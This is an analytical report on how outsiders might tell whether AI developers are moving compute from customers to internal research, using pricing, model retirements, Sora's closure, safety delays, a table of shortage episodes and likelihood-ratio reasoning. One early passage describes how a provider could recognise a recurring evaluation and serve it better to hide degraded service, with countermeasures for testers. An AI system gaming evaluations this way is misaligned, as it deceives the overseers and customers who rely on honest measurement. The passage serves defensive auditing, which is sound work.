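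The test also has to use the product as customers do. Anthropic said the three changes didn't affect its API, so an outsider testing Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong. Someone testing Claude Code with new sessions would have caught the lower default but missed the bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A thorough tester would run some tasks at the default settings and others at fixed ones, and leave some sessions idle before resuming them.

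Recording response speed and length along with the scores helps identify what changed. Lower effort usually produces shorter, quicker responses that do worse on hard questions. A smaller model may write just as much, but faster, and get fewer obscure facts right. To look for compressed weights, a tester can send a short prompt thousands of times and compare how often each next word comes up. Rounding the weights can shift these frequencies slightly, but so can an unannounced software update. If the answers arrive more slowly but score the same, a longer queue or larger batches are more likely causes.

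A developer that wanted to hide a reduction in service could recognise a test that arrives every Monday with identical wording, and give its requests more compute. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts, sending requests at irregular times and mixing in new questions of similar difficulty.

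## Price rises, retired models and delayed or cancelled products

A developer can change a usage limit in an afternoon, but raising prices, retiring a model or cancelling a product takes longer and usually has several motives. These decisions are well documented because companies announce them and journalists ask for reasons, but it is hard to tell how much a shortage of chips contributed to any of them.

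### How a price rise frees chips

When a developer raises its prices, customers stop making the requests they value least, which frees the chips that would have served those requests. The number of chips freed depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers react to a price change. If the price is multiplied by P, use is multiplied by P^(−e).

Suppose the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5 and the developer doubles its price. Use falls to 71 percent of what it was, which frees 29 percent of the serving compute, and revenue rises by 41 percent. If e is 1.5, use falls to 35 percent and revenue drops by 29 percent. When customers are less sensitive to price, as in the first case, the developer profits from the price rise even if it has no other use for the freed chips. A price rise is therefore weak evidence of a compute shortage, and even weaker evidence that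 the developer is moving compute to internal research.

Even when a shortage is the reason for a price rise, the size of the rise doesn't show what caused the shortage. Suppose a developer's chips are fully used and e is 0.5. If demand grows by 20 percent, the price has to rise by 44 percent to bring use back to what the chips can handle (1.2² = 1.44). The price has to rise by the same amount if demand stays the same and the developer moves a sixth of its serving compute to research.

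### What the list price leaves out

Developers publish prices per million tokens, but customers care about the cost of a finished task. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*. OpenAI said that shorter answers would offset part of the increase. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models, compared the bills of customers who had switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

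| Length of prompt (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Change in average cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

Costs rose in every group, but always by less than the list price did. Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, because prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens got much longer answers and their cost per token still rose by only 69 percent. Discounts probably also limited the increase. For prompts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 customers paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens, although the list price was $2.50 for input tokens and higher for output tokens. They must have got much of their input at a reduced rate, most likely because the server had cached it.

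OpenRouter's figures don't include how many attempts each task took. If an agent needed three attempts with the old model and one with the new, and each attempt used the same number of tokens, the task would cost a third less even at double the price per token. A new model may also use more compute per token, in which case the higher price partly covers the developer's higher cost. Customers lose nothing from an expensive new model as long as they can still buy the old one on the old terms.

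A company's average bill can also change even if prices don't, for instance when its staff start sending easy questions to a smaller model. A subscription's usage allowance can change while the fee stays the same. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had added a $100 ChatGPT plan and set new daily limits for people on the cheaper Plus plan. A record of monthly fees would include the new plan but not the new limits.

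### Anthropic's new terms for large companies

On 14 April 2026, during Anthropic's compute shortage, The Information reported that the company had changed its pricing for large businesses. According to Digital Today, the old Enterprise plan cost up to $200 a month per user and included a set allowance of tokens. The new one costs $20 a month per user and includes no tokens, so businesses also pay for all usage at Anthropic's standard API rates.

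The change raised the cost of heavy users and lowered the cost of light ones. An employee who had a $200 seat and uses $80 worth of tokens a month now costs the employer $100. One who uses $580 worth costs $600, three times as much as before. The two plans cost the same at $180 of use a month. Fredrik Filipsson, who helps companies negotiate software licences, estimated that costs could triple for some customers.

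Sources give different dates for the pricing change. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* puts the announcement in May 2026. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic is jacking up the price for power users* reports that Anthropic said it had introduced the new pricing in November 2025, and that an archived help page showed it by January. Existing customers move to the new terms when they renew, and Anthropic bills its Enterprise plans annually. One decision can therefore raise prices for different customers at different times over a year, including during a shortage that began after the decision.

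If Anthropic's date is right, research automation is an unlikely motive, because the company estimates that AI led less than 1 percent of its research and development as late as February 2026. The spring shortage can't have been the original reason either, although Anthropic may have expected chips to become scarce.

Low profit margins explain price rises better than a shift of compute to internal research does. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 30 percent for the last months of 2025. Anthropic was projecting about 40 percent in December, while software companies typically have 60 to 80 percent. Forrester says that flat fees stopped working once customers ran agents. Charging by the token solves that problem even for a company with plenty of chips.

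Anthropic may also have wanted to show investors better accounts before it sold shares to the public. Usage-based billing would help, because revenue then rises with the cost of serving customers. However, Anthropic introduced the new terms almost a year before it published its accounts, and higher bills could drive away the customers whose spending investors wanted to see. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. The planned share sale may have strengthened the case for the change, but low margins are enough to explain it.

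If Anthropic now raised the price of a model it already sold, losses on heavy users would be a much less likely reason than they were in 2025. Its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so its gross margin for the half-year was at least 79 percent. This figure may not be fully comparable with the earlier projection, because companies differ in where they count the cost of serving free users.

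### Retiring an old model

A developer has to keep a model's weights loaded in chip memory to answer requests promptly, even when few people use the model. Suppose one copy of an old model occupies 16 chips, and the developer keeps two copies in each of three regions so that a single fault doesn't interrupt the service. That takes 96 chips. If customers send only enough requests to fill one copy, five-sixths of the capacity is idle. If the developer retired the old model, those requests could join larger batches on servers that run a newer one, and nearly all 96 chips would be free for other work.

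Retiring unpopular models is sensible, but it can't free enough chips for a large expansion of research. Sevilla and colleagues count only four months between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. At that pace, a developer that sold each model for two years would have six on sale at any time. If each model ran on 96 chips, the six would occupy 576, a very small share of a fleet of hundreds of thousands.

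Retiring a popular model can free many chips, depending on what replaces it. If a model uses 50,000 chips and its successor can answer the same requests with 30,000, the developer frees 20,000 chips, and customers may get better answers. If there is no successor, the developer frees all 50,000 and customers have to go elsewhere. Developers usually publish retirement dates for the models on their APIs, because businesses need time to test a replacement. Any developer would be expected to retire a model on the published date with a cheaper successor already on sale, whether or not it was moving compute to research.

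Withdrawing a popular model months before its published retirement date, without notice or a replacement, would be more suspicious. A developer might do this because it urgently needed chips, but it might also have found a security flaw, lost a copyright case or been losing money on the model. GitHub dropped the Opus models from Copilot Pro even though it does little frontier research of its own.

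### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. It had launched the Sora app six months earlier. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the website and app were to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, which gave ordinary users 33 days' notice and businesses six months. OpenAI offered no new video model in its place.

Video takes far more compute than text. People invited to OpenAI's Sora app could make about five ten-second videos a day for free, which would have cost $5 at the API price of 10 cents a second. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the number of users fell from about a million to 500,000. OpenAI also faced copyright complaints and growing pressure from Anthropic.

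OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. The spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) said the Sora team would move into robotics research, but did not say where the chips would go. The company's leaders and the Journal gave different accounts of where the chips would go.

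Tangermann's *Slopped Out* reports the Journal's finding that OpenAI closed Sora to free compute for paying customers, through coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz that compute was limited "because there's so much demand". He said the Sora models were on a different branch of the technology from the GPT models, and that developing both was very hard with so little compute. OpenAI kept its image generator, which uses the GPT architecture.

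Sam Altman's account is closer to a diversion of compute to internal research. He said in a podcast interview that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies" (quoted in Business Today, *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora*, 2026). An automated researcher could be a product for customers or a tool for OpenAI's own work. Brockman described the one planned for that autumn as a system that would do the whole job of an OpenAI research scientist and "massively accelerate" the company's production of models. So at least part of what Altman had in mind was probably for OpenAI's own use.

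The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI reassigned the chips twice. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI moved Sora's compute to running Spud before announcing the closure. Spud was still unreleased, so running it would have meant testing it, training it further or letting staff use it, all of which count as research compute. Once OpenAI released the model, the same chips could go back to serving customers. Someone who checked in March would have found chips moving from customers to research, but after the launch the change might have looked like just a move from one product to another.

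Sora used only a small share of OpenAI's compute. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its videos cost about $250 million to generate in 2025, or about 3 percent of OpenAI's spending on inference. At $1 million a day, the app would have used less than 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If OpenAI had permanently moved all of that compute to research, the research share would have risen by less than one percentage point.

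The decision may have saved more compute later than it freed at the time. The Sora team had proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had each made five ten-second videos a week, the videos would have cost about $2 billion a year, at the cost per video that Sevilla and colleagues assume. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which freed research compute. Altman said another reason for keeping video out of ChatGPT was that it could encourage addictive use.

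Sora would have been an obvious product to cut in an ordinary shortage, since it was losing money and users while OpenAI's coding tools were growing. The Journal's account also names a model and products, whereas Altman's remark is vague. The closure is good evidence that OpenAI was short of compute, but much weaker evidence that research was getting a larger share.

### Models held back for safety

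A developer that had moved compute from serving customers to research might delay its next product because it had too few chips to serve it. Its own staff would already be using the model while customers waited. A developer would also delay a model that it thought was too dangerous to sell.

In November 2026, Anthropic gave safety as its reason for delaying some launches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for laws to slow AI development and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", as quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A misuse classifier is a program that screens requests and answers for signs of harmful use, such as help with a cyberattack.

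Anthropic separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson's article treats this delay and the release pause as one decision, but a release pause keeps a finished model from customers, while a training delay leaves research chips free. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay didn't affect the models already on sale.

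Anthropic had reasons to present a delay as caution, even if the real cause had been a shortage of chips for the launch. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares had begun trading on 19 November and that a group of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose by about 7 percent after the essay appeared.

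But Anthropic also restricted its own use of new models, which a company in a hurry to automate research would be reluctant to do. Amodei wrote that it had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on better models. Both measures reduce what the company can gain from moving chips to research and make the safety explanation more credible, though two weeks is short and older models can keep working on research in the meantime.

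A developer that delays a launch for genuine safety reasons can still end up moving chips to research. Suppose it has set aside 100,000 chips to serve a new model and then postpones the launch. It could use the chips to raise usage limits on its older models, but its researchers also have experiments ready to run. If the researchers get the chips for two months, research's share of compute rises and customers get less than planned. Higher usage limits on the older models during the delay would suggest that customers got at least some of the chips.

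Moving staff can also affect customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to work on safety and security, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Inference engineers help each chip answer more requests. If fewer of them do that work, service may improve more slowly, even with the same number of chips serving customers.

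A strong model that a developer uses but doesn't sell is therefore ambiguous evidence that compute is moving to research, and the stated reason for withholding the model affects how much internal use one should expect. If the developer fears misuse by outsiders, its own staff can use the model freely, just as they would if it were moving compute to research. But a developer that fears the model itself will misbehave should also restrict its use by staff and research agents, so this explanation would be hard to believe if thousands of the developer's agents ran on the model day and night.

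A developer that withheld a model for fear of misuse by hackers could still sell it to a hospital or a bank that it had vetted, at a price that covered the cost. If it turned such customers away, it might be keeping the model secret from rivals, one of the motives that Stix and colleagues describe, or it might value the chips more for its own research. Secrecy becomes a less convincing motive once rivals sell equally capable models. Fear of misuse does too, unless the developer's safeguards are worse than its rivals'.

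The amount of internal use matters most. A withheld model that runs on 3 percent of a developer's chips takes little compute from customers, however capable it is. If it runs on 30 percent, and the customers' share of all chips has fallen by a similar amount, the developer is diverting compute, whatever its reason for not selling the model. Outsiders usually can't measure this. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, employee-like access. If that access extends to compute records, they could check how heavily Anthropic uses an unreleased model.

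## How often ordinary shortages produce the same symptoms

A developer can run short of chips for its customers without giving more to research. It has to order chips and power long before it knows how much its customers will want, and demand can jump within weeks. Between March 2025 and September 2026, four large companies had at least eleven episodes of reduced service in which a lack of chips may have played a part. There is no clear evidence that the companies moved chips to research in any of them, though four of the episodes leave some room for doubt.

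### Ordering before the customers arrive

New computing capacity depends on several industries that are slow to expand. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and then used less than 80 percent of it. So it won't build one only because Sam Altman wants a hundred times more chips. Makers of the gas turbines that power data centres are just as cautious after a decade of flat sales. Memory chips also need special factories, and the few companies that can build them are fully booked.

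AI chips can't be used until they are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 the industry had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If installation took three months, the equivalent of about 16 million was running, and if it took six months, only 12 million. If a developer also needs a new data centre, building and reserving one takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026).

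Dario Amodei has explained why Anthropic doesn't guard against shortages by ordering far more compute than it expects to need. In February 2026, the company's annual revenue was around $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, and Anthropic might have to commit to about $1 trillion of compute in advance to serve that demand. Amodei said "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue then came to only $800 billion.

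Revenue could easily miss the forecast by much more than that. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the compute bill. If the forecast growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

Buying too few chips is easier to survive than buying too many. If a developer buys enough for fivefold annual growth and demand grows tenfold a year, it can serve only a quarter of that demand after two years, unless its software improves. Its business would still be 25 times its original size. Axios reports that Amodei would rather lose customers in the short term than buy too much. A company that plans this way will be short of chips whenever demand exceeds a cautious forecast.

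Buying compute more aggressively doesn't reliably prevent shortages either. OpenAI spent so heavily on compute that some investors became less keen on its shares, yet in April 2026 Greg Brockman said the company didn't have enough even for its top two priorities.

A forecast can go badly wrong within one quarter. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, or 1.78-fold a quarter, but its annualized revenue grew 3.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026. About half of that increase came after the end of February, judging by the growth rate The Information calculated. If use had grown as fast as revenue and Anthropic had only the chips it planned for, customers would have wanted almost twice as much compute as it could provide. The actual shortage seems to have been milder, since the peak-hour limits of 26 March affected about 7 percent of users. Revenue can rise faster than use when customers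 move to more expensive models, and Anthropic may have had some chips in reserve.

Chips a developer has already ordered can also arrive late. In its amended share-sale filing, Anthropic warns that capacity under contract "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers can't raise money (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Of the company's $895.4 billion in commitments of all kinds, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or comes with a right to terminate.

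### Emergency capacity

A developer that runs short of compute can rent chips already running in someone else's data centre. Anthropic announced its deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 41 days after tightening its peak-hour limits, far less time than it takes to build a data centre.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute capacity, equal to about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. According to the filing, this compute costs "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. SpaceX earned about $5 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

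These purchases could explain a drop in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute that might otherwise look like a sign of diversion. The figure fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, and giving research more chips would also have lowered it. Anthropic attributes the drop to the cost of the short-term compute. If that compute cost 50 percent more than the same chips under a long contract, the company paid about $1.7 billion extra, and without the extra cost its revenue per dollar would have been about $2.07. The filing doesn't give the actual premium. The purchases confirm a shortage but don't show its cause, because a developer that had moved chips from customers to research might also rent expensive replacements.

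### Demand from agents

A person who chats with a model can read only so many answers a day. An agent keeps generating text while it plans, writes code, tests it and tries again, and its user may read only the final result.

During OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, each agent generated an average of about 148,000 tokens an hour. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten 500-token letters a day would take about a month to generate that many.

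If 5 out of every 100 such letter-writers switched to running an agent at that rate for two hours a day, the group's total use would rise from 500,000 tokens a day to almost 2 million. Demand would nearly quadruple with no new customers. Customers' agents may work more slowly than those in OpenAI's research job, but even at a quarter of the speed they would raise the total by about 70 percent.

A forecast based on the number of subscribers would miss this growth in use per customer. So would one based on subscription income, because a flat fee stays the same however much the subscriber's agent does. Growth in the number of customers multiplies the effect. Heim said that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, developers need close to 100 times as much compute.

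### Twelve episodes from 2023 to 2026

The table lists twelve episodes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The fourth column gives any evidence of rising demand other than the company's own explanation.

| Date and company | Symptom | Explanation given | Other evidence of rising demand | What ended it | Did research gain chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, OpenAI | Waitlist for first paid plan | Demand after ChatGPT's launch | None | More servers from Microsoft | No sign |
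| March 2025, OpenAI | Limits on image generation | Demand for the new image generator | A million new users in under an hour | Compute borrowed from research | No, research lost chips |
| April to June 2025, Microsoft | Longer waits for some answers | Several possible causes, including nearly full servers | 27% more tokens | Unknown | No sign |
| August 2025, OpenAI | Rationing after GPT-5's launch | Too few chips | None | Probably new chips | No, research's share fell that year |
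| November 2025, Google | Limits on free use of Gemini 3 | Surge in demand | None | Unknown | No sign |
| February 2026, OpenAI | 105-minute outage for paying users | Too little capacity after an earlier reallocation | None | Moving capacity between customer plans | Unclear |
| March 2026, OpenAI | Closure of Sora | Compute needed for other work | Codex reached 4 million developers a week | Permanent closure | Unclear |
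| March to May 2026, Anthropic | Tighter limits at peak hours | Growing demand | Annualized revenue more than tripled in a quarter | Deal for a SpaceX data centre | Unclear |
| April to June 2026, GitHub | Paused sign-ups and tighter limits | Heavy use by agents | None | Charging by use | No sign |
| Spring 2026, Google | Cloud, search and research competing for chips | Near-term shortage of compute | Signed cloud contracts nearly doubled in a quarter | Unknown | No, researchers complained of losing chips |
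| July 2026, OpenAI | 87-minute ChatGPT disruption | Some conversations needed more capacity than was available | None | Adding and moving capacity | No sign |
| September 2026, Anthropic | 17% cut in weekly limits for Claude Code | Strong demand | Quarterly revenue rose 47% | Still in place on 1 November | Unclear |

In three of the twelve episodes, research seems to have lost compute to customers. In another five, there is no sign that research gained any. The remaining four are less clear. OpenAI didn't say where the servers missing in February had gone, and Altman linked the closure of Sora partly to automated researchers. Anthropic's accounts of both its episodes are consistent with research taking a rising share of compute. On the available evidence, diversion to research explains between zero and four of the twelve episodes.

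There is some separate evidence that demand was rising in six of the twelve cases. This evidence consists of figures from the companies themselves, but Google's and Anthropic's appeared in financial reports, where a false figure could bring legal trouble. There is also some outside evidence for the spring of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. The increase shows that compute was scarce across the market, but prices would also rise if developers were buying more compute for research.

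Eleven of the episodes fall within the 19 months from March 2025 to September 2026, or about 1.7 per company per year. If episodes occurred at random and equally often at each company, any one company would have a 58 percent chance of at least one in a given half-year. Counting only the seven episodes that raise no suspicion of diversion lowers this to 42 percent. Someone who treated every such episode as a warning would get frequent false alarms. OpenAI would cause the most, since it had three of those seven episodes.

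These rates cover only episodes that someone linked to capacity. They leave out most of the roughly 166 incidents OpenAI listed on its status page in nine months, so anyone counting every outage would get many more alarms.

### Google's shortage

Google said it was short of compute in the spring of 2026, even though it designs some of its own chips and has more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

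Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Cloud's revenue reached $31 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Google would need almost four years to deliver the work it had already sold by the spring, in contracts worth more than $460 billion. Many of those contracts are meant to run for years, so customers aren't waiting for all of that work now, but the total shows why a company whose cloud revenue has doubled can still be short of chips.

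Google's parent company, Alphabet, also spent a record $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, and paid out $9.1 billion more cash than it took in. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. Spending on that scale will eventually relieve a shortage, but not in the quarter when customers first notice it.

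### Problems with the count

Companies choose how to explain their own shortages, and citing high demand makes them look good, which matters especially to a company that wants to sell shares. A developer that had moved chips to research could give the same reason, and it would be partly true, since customers would be asking for more than the remaining chips could provide. None of these companies gave research as the main reason for a limit or an outage, but this is weak evidence that research wasn't the main reason.

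The table leaves out episodes that nobody reported. A developer can send more questions to a smaller model or put more customers in each batch without announcing it, and people may not notice. Compute moved to research in this way would also be missing from the table, so the table can give a rough idea of how often ordinary shortages cause visible symptoms, but not of how often developers move compute to research.

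The number of recorded episodes also depends on who is watching and how closely. The table has one episode from 2023, none from 2024 and seven from 2026. Agents probably made shortages more common, but journalists were also giving the subject more attention by then, and programmers who use an agent all day notice a lower limit sooner than people who ask a few questions a week. The table includes no Chinese developers, which is a serious gap because DeepSeek is known to move chips between customers and research every day.

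Some of the episodes aren't independent. Four began in the spring of 2026, when the whole industry was competing for the same chips. GitHub was also selling access to Anthropic's models, so the same customers' agents may have increased the load on both companies. Counting those four as one shortage would leave nine episodes instead of twelve.

### Developers with chips to spare

Developers ran short at different times and in different products. Axios reports that when Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in March 2026, OpenAI said it would double its own. OpenAI also announced that month that it would close Sora, citing the cost of compute. A company can evidently be short of chips overall and still raise the limits on a product that might win customers from a rival.

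SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rented whole data centres to its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, attributes the first deal to delays and mismatched chips, which made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. SpaceX might therefore have been short of good chips for its own model, Grok, while renting out chips it couldn't use well.

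The later deals are harder to explain in this way. Between May and October, Anthropic signed agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of the compute. It also reports SpaceX's view that the contracts bring in money now and let it move the compute back to its own AI later. Elon Musk said that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back.

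By November, SpaceX was looking for more customers to rent its chips. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese report on research by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, describes a cut in the rent for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid roughly that. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, about 23 percent below the going rate.

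Anthropic's decision doesn't necessarily mean it had too many chips. The company has said it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it arrives, and 50,000 H200s provide less than 5 percent of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the replacements came late, customers could face an ordinary shortage in early 2027 even though Anthropic had recently given up chips.

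Anthropic might also end up with too much computing capacity. Kahn reports that customers had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of its services as of June, while Anthropic's filing listed at least $475 billion of its own future cloud purchases. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. If growth kept slowing, Anthropic would have overestimated demand, after underestimating it and running short of capacity in the spring.

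In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some developers seemed to have rented more servers than they could use. McKay's *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (2026) adds that, according to one broker, a well-known AI startup with tens of millions of dollars a month in revenue from its main business had begun to resell compute. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their chips whenever they weren't training new models. The startup is tiny compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, so its spare servers are weak evidence of whether the leading developers had any.

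Rental prices don't yet point to a general glut. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives two measures of the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Over three months, one rose from $6.38 to $8.92 and the other from $5.52 to $6.62. McKay notes that such figures come mostly from small specialist cloud companies, and cites reports that prices for multi-year contracts had fallen considerably. Hourly rents could rise while multi-year prices fell if chips were scarce in December but buyers expected plenty of them later.

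Demand was also still growing, at least in tokens. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that customers' use of AI had surged while growth in their spending had slowed sharply, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to compete. A developer can therefore need more chips to serve its customers while finding it harder to pay for them.

### What a developer's spare chips imply

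A developer that is offering chips for rent is not short of that kind of chip. If it tightened its customers' limits in the same month, an ordinary shortage would be a poor explanation. Its spare chips might be too old to run its newest model, it might be losing money on heavy users, or it might be keeping its best chips for research.

The timing matters because a lease can last for years. A company that rented out a data centre in May under a three-year contract could be short of chips by September and unable to take the data centre back. SpaceX has more freedom, since after an initial period either side can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX took back a large data centre and Grok's customers saw no improvement, it would be reasonable to ask whether the chips had gone to research.

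Renting out spare chips is also evidence of how much a developer values research compute. A developer that rents out a chip for $5 an hour presumably expects less than $5 of benefit from another hour of experiments on it. If AI agents had made research compute extremely valuable, the developer would have kept any chip that could run the agents' experiments and used it in the weeks between large training runs. The startup's decision to resell compute suggests that its own research compute was not yet that valuable.

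The rate of 1.7 episodes per company per year comes from a period when chips were scarce. If chips become plentiful in 2027, ordinary shortages should become rarer. A long cut in service at a company that could easily get more chips would then be much more surprising than the same cut was in the spring of 2026.

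## How to tell diversion from an ordinary shortage

When a developer tightens its limits, diversion becomes more likely, but how much more depends on how likely diversion was beforehand and on how often an ordinary shortage would have led to the same cut.

### What one symptom is worth

Suppose we look at a thousand quarters, each at a single developer, and 2 percent of them include a large diversion, in which the developer moves at least a tenth of all its compute from customers to research. Suppose also that customers notice some symptom, such as tighter limits or slower answers, in 90 percent of the quarters with a large diversion and 60 percent of the others. Nobody has measured these figures, and they are only an illustration.

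Suppose 20 of 1,000 quarters contain a large diversion, and customers notice a symptom in 18 of them. Customers also notice a symptom in 588 of the other 980 quarters. Then only 18 of the 606 quarters with a symptom, or about 3 percent, contain a large diversion.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the number of times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, which here is 90/60, or 1.5. To update a probability, write it as odds and multiply:

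odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of diversion were 2 to 98 and are now 3 to 98. A rarer combination of symptoms can raise them much more. If the combination appears in 30 percent of quarters with a large diversion and 1 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the original odds become 60 to 98.

| What customers see | With a large diversion | Without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of diversion afterwards |
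|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symptom | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| The rare combination | 30% | 1% | 30 | 38% |
| No symptom | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

The 60 percent includes mild symptoms. If serious episodes occur at the recorded rate of 1.7 per company per year, a company would have at least one in about 35 percent of quarters. Seeing one would then raise the probability of diversion to about 5 percent.

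The 38 percent estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that large diversions happen in 2 percent of quarters. If they happen in 10 percent, the rare combination makes diversion 77 percent likely, and if they happen in 0.5 percent, only 13 percent likely. The 1 percent is also a guess. The record since March 2025 covers four companies for 19 months, or about 25 company-quarters, and no episode in it clearly shows the whole combination. That is consistent with a rate of 1 percent, but also with rates up to about 11 percent. At 11 percent, the probability of diversion would fall from 38 percent to 5 percent.

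### The joint pattern

The combination to look for has five parts:

- The developer's total compute rises while the number of tokens it serves, or its revenue, stalls.
- The cuts in service hold at all hours.
- Rivals' customers are unaffected.
- Copies of the developer's models that cloud companies host keep working normally.
- New chips bring customers no relief.

A developer with no new chips can have tight usage limits and flat token counts just because every chip is busy. But if a developer adds chips while it is turning customers away, the number of tokens it serves should grow. If it doesn't, the developer must be using the new chips for something else, leaving them idle, or using more compute on each token.

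Outsiders seldom see token counts, so they may have to rely on revenue, which can stall for reasons unrelated to chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites the Financial Times on OpenAI's "sluggish start to the year". OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and in April it said that it was short of compute, so the evidence that spring partly fit diversion. But OpenAI had also offered to double its usage limits in March, which would be odd for a company moving compute away from customers. Its annualized revenue then rose 35 percent within one quarter, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. The slow start was probably due to customers being less keen on the older models.

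The time of day matters because a transfer of compute affects service in the quieter hours only if it is large (more than 30 percent of serving compute in the earlier weekday-peak example). This test will get weaker as more customers leave agents running overnight, because demand will then fall less after office hours.

Comparing a developer with its rivals helps to rule out causes that affect the whole industry, such as scarce chips, a surge in the use of agents or a fault at a shared supplier. A developer can still run short when its rivals don't if it underestimated demand for its own services.

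Cloud-hosted copies of a model help to tell a surge in demand from a transfer of chips to internal research. If demand surges, the copies on Amazon's Bedrock service should get busier along with the developer's own. After a transfer, the Bedrock copies should run as before for at least the first few days, though customers who can't get what they need from the developer may then switch to Bedrock and slow it down too.

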